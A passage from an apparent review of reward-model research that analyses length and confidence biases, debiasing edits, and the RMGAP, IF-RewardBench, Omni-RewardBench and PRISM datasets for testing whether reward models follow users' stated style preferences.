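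Reward models are less consistent about length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a correct answer padded to about 477 words. Padding should not affect whether a model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they selected training data to prevent a preference for length.

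This seems to contradict EvalueSteer, where both Skywork models favoured longer answers. But Fein and colleagues' results show the same contrast within a single model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalised padding in the maths test, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 rose with length (correlation 0.267). A reward model evidently doesn't have one fixed preference about length. Padding a finished calculation is different from expanding a 49-word opinion, and other qualities often vary with length in ordinary answers.

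The same tests support EvalueSteer's finding on confidence more broadly. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Someone who asks for a cautious tone is therefore working against a strong default preference for confident answers, which also rewards unjustified certainty when the answer is wrong.

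### Would removing a length preference hurt people who want long answers?

In one of several attempts to remove such defaults, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs of responses in which the one with the unwanted feature always loses. This reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on RewardBench scores. But the pairs include no user who asked for the feature, so a model could learn, for example, that longer responses are worse for everyone.

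Fein and colleagues edit the reward model without retraining it. Write the score as $r = w \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text and $w$ the list of weights in its last layer. Averaging $h$ over long answers and subtracting the average over short ones gives a direction $p$ that stands for length. The edit removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ (scaled to length 1), so the new score is

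$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues say they want only to stop length from overriding correctness, not to make scores neutral about length in general.

What the edit does for a user who asks for a long answer depends on how the reward model represents that request. Let $\Delta h(s)$ be the difference between the representations of a long and a short answer when the user has stated preference $s$. The edit lowers the long answer's lead by

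$$(w \cdot p)\,(p \cdot \Delta h(s)).$$

If this amount is the same for every statement, the edit removes only the default, and a request for length changes the scores as much as before. If the request works by changing the size of length's effect along $p$, the edit also removes part of the response to the request. In the worst case, the reward model can no longer tell the two answers apart by length, and accuracy on pairs that differ only in length falls to 50%.

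Even the good case has a cost for some users. Take the figures from the inflation example, where the long answer led by 1.2 points by default and a stated preference moved the gap by 0.8. Suppose that other differences between the answers add a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The wanted answer then wins this often:

| User's request | With the default | Default removed |
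|---|---:|---:|
| A long answer | 98% | 79% |
| A short answer | 34% | 79% |
| Average of both | 66% | 79% |

Removing the default hurts the user who wants a long answer, because the default had been helping, but the user who wants a short one gains more. Under these assumptions, removing it always raises the average as long as the reward model responds to the request in the right direction. To restore the first user's 98%, developers would have to make the model respond more strongly to what users ask for. The results from RPR suggest that training on pairs with opposite statements could do this.

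When a user states no preference, the best default is whatever most people like. Most people like lists, so removing a reward model's preference for them could make its rankings worse for these users.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts its corrections to each dataset. It prepares an edit to the reward model for each of several features, including length and confidence. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. When the edited reward models were used to select answers or train language models, unnecessary verbosity fell and judged quality stayed about the same.

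This adapts the correction to a dataset but not to a user. It also selects edits without information about which answers are right, so it can't distinguish a bias from a preference that users stated. If everyone in a dataset has asked for long answers, a good reward model's scores should rise with length, which could lead BiasReducer to apply the length edit. EvalueSteer's verbosity pairs would be a useful check, since they include users who want the longer answer and users who want the shorter one. Researchers could run a reward model on these pairs before and after an edit and report results for the two groups separately.

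## RMGAP: four styles of answer to one question

RMGAP, which Zhou and Li released in May 2026, puts the user's style preferences in the question itself, whereas EvalueSteer puts them in a separate profile. Each item has four answers in different styles, and the reward model has to pick the one that suits the way the user asked. There are 1,097 items: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning (maths and code) and 222 in safety. Each item has 12 prompts, for a total of 13,164.

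### Building an item

Zhou and Li started with 5,551 prompts from seven public datasets. They removed duplicates and any prompt that already gave the model a role, since a role could interfere with the styles they planned to add. That left 3,371 prompts, about a third of which became finished items.

The prompts in the safety domain sound dangerous but are harmless. One of the domain's two sources, *XSTest* (2023), lists "What is armed robbery?" as a harmless question about an alarming term, and RMGAP has an item about armed robbery. Zhou and Li also dropped any safety item that had a refusal among its answers. The safety score therefore measures how well a reward model matches style on sensitive subjects, not whether it recognises a harmful answer.

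Each answer has a style profile with five dimensions, and each dimension has five levels. The table shows the two ends and the middle.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Casual | Neutral | Highly formal |
| Conciseness | Terse | Moderate | Verbose |
| Technicality | Everyday terms | Semi-technical | Highly specialised |
| Objectivity | Highly subjective | Balanced | Strictly objective |
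| Structure | Fragmented | Organised | Rigorous |

This allows $5^5 = 3{,}125$ profiles. Zhou and Li chose four for each item and kept them well apart. If $p_k$ is the level of profile $p$ on dimension $k$, the distance between two profiles is

$$d(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} |p_k - q_k|.$$

The largest possible distance is 20, and the rule was that any two profiles in an item must be at least 8 apart.

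Language models then did most of the work:

1. One of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, wrote an answer for each profile.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B graded the four answers from 1 to 10 for quality, for how much their styles differed and for how closely their meanings agreed. The item needed at least a 7 on all three, with quality averaged over the answers. GPT-5.1 decided when the two reviewers disagreed.
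3. A model read all four answers and wrote a prompt for each, describing a situation in which only that answer would fit.
4. The same reviewers graded the prompts for clarity, for how strongly each one favoured its intended answer and for how well it matched that answer's content. The averages again had to reach 7.
5. A model reworded each prompt twice, and a program compared the versions to check that they were similar enough in meaning.

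In the Multifaceted Collection, the system messages were written before the answers, so an answer to one message could easily suit another. RMGAP's prompt writer could see the competing answers and choose a situation that ruled them out. But because the answers weren't written for these prompts, an answer may lack something requested in its prompt.

The answers in each item normally come from a single writer, which removes another possible source of bias. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text by the language model they were built from, and this could skew a comparison between answers from different writers.

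### The armed robbery item

Zhou and Li print this item in full. The table paraphrases it.

| Style profile | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective, loosely structured | Someone preparing legal documents needs a precise, objective definition in standard legal terms | A definition in two sentences |
| Casual, verbose, everyday terms, highly subjective, rigorously structured | Someone running a safety workshop has to explain the crime to teenagers in a conversational tone, including its consequences | A chatty explanation that describes a bank robbery |
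| Informal, moderate length, everyday terms, subjective, fragmented | Someone wants just the basics, without legal jargon | Three plain sentences |
| Highly formal, verbose, everyday terms, balanced, rigorously structured | Someone requests a detailed legal analysis of the crime's elements, the usual methods and the reasons for harsh penalties | A long, formal paragraph on the legal elements and penalties |

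The item doesn't quite follow the rules. The workshop and legal analysis profiles differ only in formality, by four levels, and objectivity, by two. Their distance is therefore 6, below the stated minimum of 8. The legal analysis is also supposed to use everyday terms, but it includes the phrase "unlawfully depriving another person of their property". These slips matter less than they might seem to, because the prompt writer worked from the answers, not the profiles.

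The prompts also match their answers only loosely, which matters more. The prompt for the legal analysis calls for the robbers' usual methods and society's reasons for punishing them severely, but the answer barely covers either. A lawyer who needs a precise definition might well prefer the legal analysis to the two-sentence answer, since it is just as formal and sets out the elements of the crime more fully, but a reward model that made the same choice would get the item wrong.

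### A wish inside the request

RMGAP has no system message; the preference is part of the user's prompt. Zhou and Li told the prompt writer not to use style labels such as "formal" or "concise", but elsewhere they call the prompts explicit preference instructions. In the armed robbery prompts, some preferences are explicit and others are implied. One prompt contains the word "objective", the name of a level on one of the dimensions, and another rules out legal jargon. But the first prompt contains no request for a short definition, so the reward model has to infer this preference from the fact that someone is drafting a legal document.

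This puts RMGAP between the criteria and scenarios versions of RPR. GPT-4 Turbo was about 15 points less accurate on scenarios than on criteria, so some RMGAP errors are probably wrong guesses about what the user wants. A system message such as "keep answers short" leaves less to guess, so a reward model might follow it better than its RMGAP score suggests.

RMGAP always presents the preference with the request, so it does not test the difficulties specific to system messages. A system message may be long, most of it may be irrelevant to the question, and the reward model may have seen few such messages in training.

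It also mixes the preference with the task, so researchers would have to replace the whole prompt, perhaps with the original question, to measure no-context accuracy. The four prompts also differ in the content they request. For example, the legal analysis prompt mentions penalties in various jurisdictions, and only one of the four answers mentions jurisdictions. A reward model could pick the right answer by matching that word, without assessing formality or length. JANUS-RM tended to use a similar shortcut, rewarding answers that paraphrased the system message.

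### Three measures

Pairwise accuracy compares the intended answer with each of the other three. Best-of-four accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if the intended answer scores highest of the four. Ranking consistency is how often the reward model puts the four answers in the same order under all three phrasings of a prompt.

As with other reversed pairs, a reward model that always ranks the four answers in the same order, without ties, scores exactly 50% on pairs. It scores 25% on best-of-four because each answer is the intended one for a quarter of the prompts. A general bias toward long or difficult text, which Ghate and colleagues found in several models, therefore can't raise a model's score on RMGAP.

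The earlier conversion from accuracy to the share of pairs followed works here too, since every pair of answers appears with prompts that favour each side. For best-of-four accuracy it needs a small change. If a reward model picks the right answer on a share $f$ of the prompts and keeps a fixed ranking on the rest, then

$$A = f + \frac{1-f}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{4A - 1}{3}.$$

### What the models scored

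Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations: eight scalar reward models, 14 setups in which a general language model acts as the reward model, and two implicit reward models. They ran the language models in four ways:

- **Marks.** The model reads one answer and gives it a whole number from 1 to 10.
- **Ranking.** The model reads all four answers and puts them in order.
- **Yes or no.** The model decides whether an answer is good, and the score is the log-probability it gives to "yes".
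- **Answer probability.** The score depends on how likely the model would be to write the answer itself.

The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Judge, ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge, ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge, yes or no | 66.8% | 43.8% |
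| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Scalar | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge, ranking | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Judge, marks | 58.1% | 34.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge, marks | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge, marks | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge, marks | 30.0% | 9.6% |

The best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, means that the model followed the prompt on about 40% of pairs, assuming it guessed at random on the rest. Under the same assumption, the best accuracy when choosing among four answers, 49.27%, corresponds to following about 32% of prompts.

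Much of the drop from 70% to 49% occurs because the intended answer has to win three comparisons at once. Zhou and Li take the drop as a sign that reward models can't reliably pick the best of several answers, but if the three comparisons were independent, an accuracy of 70% on each would give only $0.7^3 = 34\%$. The actual figure is higher because wins and losses cluster. On some prompts the intended answer beats every other answer, and on others it loses to several, as one would expect if its default ranking decides many cases.

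**Scalar models.** Seven of the eight scalar models scored between 62% and 70% on pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained the top-scoring model and others in its series on 26 million preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry method. For part of the data, a language model wrote a guideline for each pair on what would make an answer to that request better, and the annotators used these guidelines. The reward model reads only the request and the answer, but it may have learned from these labels that the best style depends on the request.

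The same model scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2. Its sister model, built on Llama 3.1, leads that benchmark with 84.1% but scores lower than the first model on RMGAP, at only 46.6%. The Llama version has a larger lead on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, at 66.3% to 50.0%. Checking a rule such as "don't use the letter u" is evidently a different skill from matching a style to a situation.

How Zhou and Li ran an LLM judge mattered about as much as which model they used. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.8% with the yes-or-no method and 43.8% when it gave marks, although the instructions set out nearly the same criteria. When both models rank the answers, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 beats the 7-billion-parameter model by 11.5 points on pairs and 12.4 on best-of-four. Zhou and Li conclude that size isn't the only problem because the large model beats the small one's best result by only a few points,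 but that compares ranking in the large model with the yes-or-no method in the small one. They didn't test a large model with the yes-or-no method, which could do better still.

The instructions also put the judges at a disadvantage. All three sets tell the judge to value relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, and to check whether the answer addresses the request "comprehensively", which works against the short answers. None mentions style or the user's situation, so the judges have no chance to treat the preference as an explicit criterion. The largest judges are also open models from 2025, so the results don't show how today's strongest models would do.

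The answer-probability method reached about 60% to 61% on pairs, which is surprisingly good given how little the words after the opening count. Each token counts for 7% less than the one before, so the first ten carry more than half of the total weight. An opening such as "So, armed robbery is basically" may be enough to reveal the style.

**Implicit reward models.** Both models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). An answer's score is how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before DPO. Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4% on pairs, 7.3 points below the scalar model from the same Tulu 3 family, and Zephyr-7B-Beta scored 54.5%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect low scores. Under the paper's assumptions, implicit reward models fail to generalise to answers that weren't in the training data, and every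 answer in RMGAP is likely to be new to them. Length may add to the problem, since the score is a sum over tokens and long answers have more of them.

### How a judge can do worse than chance

Llama-3.1-8B's 30% doesn't mean that it understood the preferences and ranked the answers backwards. Ties count as errors, and whole-number marks produce many of them. If a judge ties on a share $t$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of the others, its accuracy is

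$$A = (1 - t)\,a.$$

When Llama-3.1-8B ranked all four answers at once, it scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. If it also guessed when giving marks, so that $a = 0.5$, ties on 40% of the pairs would bring its score to exactly 30%. Ties lower best-of-four accuracy more. With marks of 8, 8, 7 and 6, neither top answer counts as the winner, even if one is the intended answer.

A reasonable judge can also score poorly because ties earn no credit. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.8% when ranking answers but 52.5% when giving them marks. If it was as accurate on untied pairs as it was when ranking, ties on about 23% of the pairs would explain the lower score. Half credit for each tie would raise that score to about 64%. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for ties because Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give several answers the same mark.

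Averaging over the marks a model was likely to give, as Pitis and colleagues did for the Llama judges, is a better fix than partial credit. It might turn two marks of 8 into 7.9 and 8.2. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this average consistently beat the single most likely mark, partly because it separates answers that would otherwise tie. The yes-or-no method has the same advantage, which probably explains much of its 23-point lead over marks in Qwen2.5-7B. RMGAP's lowest scores therefore mostly reflect the coarseness of the marks and are weak evidence about whether these models notice style.

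### The same wish in other words

The most consistent scalar model kept its ranking across all three phrasings in 60% of cases, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so in 58%. The two DPO models reached 56% and 59%. Judges that ranked the answers were far less stable. Qwen3-235B kept its ranking in 16% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 10% and Qwen2.5-7B in under 2%. Random orderings would match about 0.2% of the time, since there are 24 possible orders and the second and third rankings must both match the first.

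Zhou and Li attribute the instability to the number of possible orders and to small changes in the prompt. Answer position may also contribute, because they shuffled the four answers before each ranking, and a judge that favours whichever answer comes first could change its ranking even if the prompt stayed the same. Repeating one prompt with several shuffles would show how much of the instability is due to position. The measure also counts a swap between the two worst answers as a failure, although it wouldn't change which answer the user receives.

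A changed ranking is not always a mistake, either. One prompt about armed robbery begins "Hey, could you explain", while both of its paraphrases begin "Please describe". The casual greeting is a clue that the user would like an informal answer, and the paraphrases leave it out.

High consistency isn't enough by itself either, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 100%. RM-Mistral-7B is the only scalar model with accuracy at chance (50.0% and 25.2%), and it is almost certainly the one with a consistency of just 0.6%. If it had kept to a default ranking, its consistency would be high, so the near-random scores point to a fault in how the model ran. Pitis and colleagues measured 67.9% on Multifaceted Bench for what appears to be the same model, which makes a fault more likely.

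### How far the labels can be trusted

RMGAP isolates style best in the reasoning domain. A program checks the final answers to maths problems against the known solution and runs the code against tests, so a reward model can't succeed there just by picking the correct answer. The best scalar model scored 65.9% on these pairs, compared with about 73% on chat and safety. Zhou and Li suggest that maths and code leave less room for style, which makes the answers harder to tell apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B detected more of the differences in style than the scalar model did. When ranking, it scored 70.6% on reasoning, about the same as on safety and five points better than on writing.

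In the other three domains, models did most of the checking. They graded how closely the four answers agreed in meaning, but answers graded 7 out of 10 could still differ in accuracy or completeness. An item could also pass with one bad prompt, because the prompts' grades were averaged. If the four prompts were graded 9, 9, 8 and 2 for how strongly they favour their intended answers, the average would be 7, which is enough to pass.

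The reviewers also had an easier task than the reward models. They were told which answer each prompt was meant to favour and only had to grade how well the prompt favoured it. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the reviewers, later had to find the intended answer without being told, and it succeeded on fewer than half of the prompts. Its instructions for that test were different, but the result still suggests that some prompts seem to clearly favour one answer only if the reader already knows which one is intended. A fairer check would hide the intended answer from the reviewers and keep only the prompts on which they found it.

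Doubtful labels are unlikely to account for most of the errors. If a second answer suited the user just as well as the intended one on a fifth of the prompts, a perfect reward model would still score 90% on best-of-four, because it would be right on all the other prompts and on half of these. A perfect model would drop to 49% only if nearly every prompt had a second answer that was just as good.

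Zhou and Li acknowledge that the models might rank differently if people had written the prompts and answers. Human judgements, such as those behind *IF-RewardBench* (2026), would also show how often users prefer the intended answer.

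## IF-RewardBench and Omni-RewardBench: system prompts and free-form preferences

Language models checked most of RMGAP's labels, but two other benchmarks rely on people. A team from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released *IF-RewardBench* in March 2026, mainly to test whether judges notice when an answer breaks an instruction. Of its 842 instructions, 247 test whether answers follow a system prompt. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced Omni-RewardBench in *Omni-Reward*. It attaches a written preference to each pair of answers and tests whether judges can tell which answer fits the preference better.

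### Three bullet points or a friendly tone

A short program can check whether an answer obeys the constraint "use exactly three bullet points." Preferences like "be friendly" and "don't get too technical" are matters of degree. No clear line separates friendly answers from unfriendly ones, so it is often easier to say which of two answers is friendlier than whether either is friendly enough.

The difference affects how a benchmark can label pairs. The first rule can't decide between two answers that each have three bullet points. A wish for friendliness can still favour one of two friendly answers, but people may disagree about which. A wish can also be taken too far. For someone who wants an answer that isn't too technical, simplifying helps only until the answer loses what they needed to know.

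Many preferences can be stated either as a matter of degree ("keep it short") or as a checkable rule ("use fewer than 50 words"). Others mix the two. If an instruction says to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling, a program can find the bold words but can't reliably decide which adjectives express feelings.

### How IF-RewardBench ranks a list of answers

For each instruction, a language model drafted a checklist of constraints, and people corrected it. System-prompt instructions have 5.9 constraints on average. One language model then wrote all eight answers to an instruction, which keeps differences in writing style small.

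Twenty-two annotators, all with a university degree or studying for one, marked whether each answer met each constraint. Two annotators judged each answer, and they initially agreed on 92% of judgements. A third reviewed all their disagreements and about a third of the judgements they agreed on. Where an instruction came with a checking program, the team used the program instead of annotators.

The team turned these marks into comparisons with a strict rule. One answer beats another only if it meets every constraint the other meets, and at least one more. Take three answers and three constraints:

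| Answer | Three bullet points | Under 100 words | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |

A beats B. Neither can be compared with C, because both meet a constraint that C breaks, and C meets one that both break. Under this rule, no one has to decide whether tone matters more than bullet points, a question that makes many pairs in Multifaceted Bench hard to label.

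Annotators then reviewed the comparisons and kept 71.2% of them. They removed pairs in which the losing answer was better written, the two answers differed a lot in ways unrelated to the instruction, or both answers broke a constraint but the loser broke it less badly. This makes the labels cleaner, but as in RewardBench 2, it tends to exclude cases where the wanted answer looks worse by ordinary standards. The benchmark doesn't reverse its system prompts either, so it mainly tests whether a judge detects broken rules, not whether a stated preference can overturn the judge's default ranking.

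### How many constraints concern tone, length or audience?

IF-RewardBench sorts constraints into seven categories: numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation and action. The paper charts their distribution but doesn't discuss it in the text. The categories don't quite match the dimensions in other benchmarks, so even exact shares wouldn't show how many constraints concern tone, length or audience. Length falls under numerical, along with rules such as "provide two different solutions", while tone falls under style, along with literary genre and narrative perspective. Situation covers the role a model should play, and none of the seven definitions mentions the reader's expertise.

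### Scores on system prompts

The benchmark measures rankings with Kendall's correlation. If a judge ranks $C$ comparisons correctly and $D$ incorrectly, with no ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A perfect ranking has a correlation $\tau$ of 1, and guessing scores about 0. The share of pairs ranked correctly is $(1 + \tau)/2$, so a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are ranked correctly.

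The test has two versions. In one, the judge receives the checklist and decides whether each answer meets each constraint. In the other, it compares whole answers and has to find the constraints itself. Scalar reward models can do only the second version.

| Judge | Single-turn, checklist | System prompt, checklist | Single-turn, no checklist | System prompt, no checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
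| People | 0.789 | 0.761 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.639 | 0.619 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.521 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.359 | 0.189 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.244 | 0.352 | 0.189 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.153 | 0.039 |

With a checklist, system prompts are no harder than single-turn instructions for most of these judges. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, ranks about 81% of the system-prompt comparisons correctly, compared with about 88% for people. Without a checklist, every judge does worse on system prompts. Gemini-3-Flash falls to about 74% accuracy and the Skywork reward model to about 52%, barely better than guessing.

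Even with the checklist, judges are much better at recognising constraints that an answer meets than constraints it breaks. On system prompts, Gemini-3-Pro has an F1 score of 0.904 for constraints met and 0.662 for constraints broken, while Qwen-3-32B scores 0.842 and 0.415. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

The drop without a checklist seems to come mostly from items taken from IHEval, an existing benchmark in which the user often contradicts the system prompt. These items make up about a fifth of the system-prompt instructions. In one example, the system prompt requires three bullet points, four sections and at least two words in capitals, but the user asks for a blog post with five bullet points, two sections and no words in capitals. Under the benchmark's rules the system prompt takes priority, so the answer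 with three bullet points should rank higher.

Most judges choose the other answer. The table gives their correlations on the IHEval items and their estimated correlations on the remaining system-prompt items. The estimates assume that the published score is a plain average over all 247 instructions, 50 of which come from IHEval.

| Judge, no checklist | IHEval items | Other system-prompt items (estimate) | Single-turn |
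|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.161 | 0.57 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.211 | 0.46 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.474 | 0.38 | 0.397 |
| GLM-4.6 | −0.568 | 0.38 | 0.359 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.454 | 0.16 | 0.189 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.489 | 0.17 | 0.153 |

Without the IHEval items, most of these judges find system prompts about as hard as single-turn instructions. Putting a demand in the system prompt therefore doesn't seem to make it much harder to follow unless the user asks for the opposite. The checklist removes the difficulty of conflicting instructions by listing only the constraints that count, so the judge doesn't have to decide whose instructions take priority.

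The LLM judges' instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they tell the judge to pick the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better" and never mention that the system prompt takes priority. That can't explain the Skywork model's result, since a scalar reward model receives no judging instructions. Its correlation of −0.489 means that it ranks about 74% of these comparisons incorrectly. A model that couldn't detect formatting rules would score close to zero, so the Skywork model probably does detect them but gives more weight to the user's latest request. A default preference for longer answers could also contribute. In another example, the system prompt allows one sentence and the user wants at least two, so a reward model with that preference would also make the wrong choice.

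### Preferences that three researchers wrote by hand

Omni-RewardBench has 3,725 comparisons in nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The text-only part has 417 comparisons, with questions from RPR and from RMB, a general reward model benchmark.

Three computer science PhD students who co-wrote the paper also wrote the preferences. Their guidelines were to read the question and both answers, then describe in full sentences one or more ways to compare the answers. For each description, all three labelled one answer as better or the two as equal. They discarded 23% of the items because the preference was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they disagreed about the label. Discarding disagreements makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the preferences about degree that are hardest to judge.

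One item in Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), the conference version of *Omni-Reward*, is a question about what a superposition state is in quantum physics. The first answer mentions a linear combination of eigenstates, and the second compares the state to a coin spinning in the air. The first is the better answer under a preference for research-level treatment with formal definitions and equations, and the second is better under a preference for something intuitive for readers with no technical background. As printed, the first answer contains no equation, so it would fail a strict check against the research-level preference, but it wins because it comes closer to meeting that preference than the second answer does.

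Some items have no such reversal. In one, the user wants the password to a neighbour's wifi, and the stated preference is for an answer that strongly discourages unethical behaviour. One answer declines and suggests legal alternatives, while the other adds possible ways to find the password. Many reward models would presumably choose the first answer even without the stated preference.

### Scores with a stated preference

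The scores imply that 51 of the 417 text comparisons are ties. The table gives accuracy on the other 366.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 88.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | LLM judge | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 86.9% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | Scalar | 85.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | LLM judge | 74.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B-Reward | Scalar | 68.9% |

The standard error near the top is about 1.7 percentage points, so the first four models are too close to rank. Each pair of answers has 2.7 preferences on average, which suggests the test has only about 150 different pairs.

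These accuracies aren't enough to calculate the share of pairs on which a model follows the preference. That would require reversed pairs, or at least the accuracy without the preference. Jin and colleagues instead recorded which answer each model chose without the preference, then divided the comparisons by whether that choice matched the label. When given the preference, the models were less accurate on comparisons they had gotten wrong without it than on those they had gotten right, by 26.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

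If we assume that GPT-4o-mini's default choice was wrong on 30% of comparisons, its accuracy of 74.4% across all tasks would combine about 82% where the default was right and 56% where it was wrong. The published differences also cover all the tasks, not only text. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, because a model that can't tell two answers apart will often be wrong both with and without the preference.

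### Training a reward model on stated preferences

Omni-RewardModel-BT is a scalar reward model that reads the preference as a system message. Jin and colleagues trained it on 248,000 ordinary comparisons and 69,000 with a stated preference. To make the second kind, they gave GPT-4o an existing pair of answers and had it write a preference that favoured one of them. Three other models then checked the label.

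Leaving the comparisons with stated preferences out of the training data lowered accuracy on the text part from 85.8% to 62.3%. That is below the 74.0% of MiniCPM-o-2.6, the language model the reward model was built from, although the comparison isn't quite fair because MiniCPM acted as a judge and wrote a critique before choosing. A reward model trained only on general preferences can evidently be worse at using a stated preference than the language model it came from. RPR gave similar evidence, but its training and test preferences came from the same process, whereas here GPT-4o wrote the training preferences and people wrote the test preferences.

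A reward model trained only on comparisons of written answers to questions about images scored 85.8% on the text part, the same as one trained on the full mixture. One trained only on comparisons of generated images and videos scored 59.8%, even though some of those comparisons also came with stated preferences. Learning to apply preferences to images and videos doesn't seem to teach a reward model to apply them to text.

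### Are checkable constraints easier?

IF-RewardBench provides the most direct evidence. With the checklist, LLM judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on style and situation constraints, where they also trailed humans the most. Noisy labels can't fully explain this, since human performance dropped less on the same items. The judges answered yes or no to one constraint at a time, so the result doesn't show how scalar reward models handle the same constraints.

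The yes-or-no format may also make preferences about degree harder to judge. A judge could easily see which of two answers is friendlier and still be unsure whether either is friendly enough to pass. In Omni-RewardBench, judges compare two answers instead, and the best judges get 88% of the text part right even though many of its preferences seem to be about degree. But that score may simply reflect easier pairs, since the answers come from 15 different language models, while all the answers to one instruction in IF-RewardBench come from the same model.

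The two Skywork scalar reward models compared earlier had different results. The Llama version did much better on RewardBench 2's checkable rules than on RMGAP's styles, while the Qwen version scored about the same on both. The answers in the two tests also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of asking for a checkable rule rather than a style.

A fair test would keep the answers the same and change only the wording of the preference. In EvalueSteer, concise answers average well under 100 words and verbose answers average well over 100, so "use at most 100 words" and "keep it brief" should usually favor the same answer. If a reward model followed one instruction more often than the other on those pairs, the difference would be due to the wording.

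## PRISM: preferences stated by real users

The researchers who wrote Omni-RewardBench's preferences could see both answers, so every preference is relevant to its pair of answers. Ordinary users say what they want before they see any answers. PRISM, the dataset that supplied EvalueSteer's questions, records what people said they wanted and which answers they later chose. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They aimed for census-representative samples in the UK and the US, but the participants as a whole are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

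### What participants said they wanted

Before talking to any model, each participant wrote two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave, whatever the task. This text is in effect a system message, with a median length of 40 words. One participant wrote "Don't be creative unless I ask you to", and another "Be friendly and uplifting". In a separate box for other wishes, someone wrote "Keep responses brief and expands only when prompted".

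Some wishes conflict. One participant wanted answers that sound "more human", while another wanted an AI that "doesn't pretend to be human". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats the statements as "top of mind" preferences because participants spent a median of 13 minutes on the entire survey.

Participants also rated how important several attributes of an answer were to them, using a slider with a hidden scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89. Ratings varied much more for whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

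The written statements also often describe qualities that nearly everyone wants. "Factual" is the most frequent adjective in them, and neither "short" nor "concise" is among the top 20. A preference that all users share is no basis for ranking two answers differently for different people, so many of these statements can't test whether a reward model changes its ranking when the stated preference changes, as the statements in a reversed pair can.

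### How participants chose

Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two versions of each later reply. Afterwards, participants rated their chosen first answer on seven attributes and rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. The dataset contains 68,371 rated answers.

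Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to around 50 words so that length wouldn't dominate the ratings. With answers already this short, a request for brevity can make less difference.

### PersonalRewardBench

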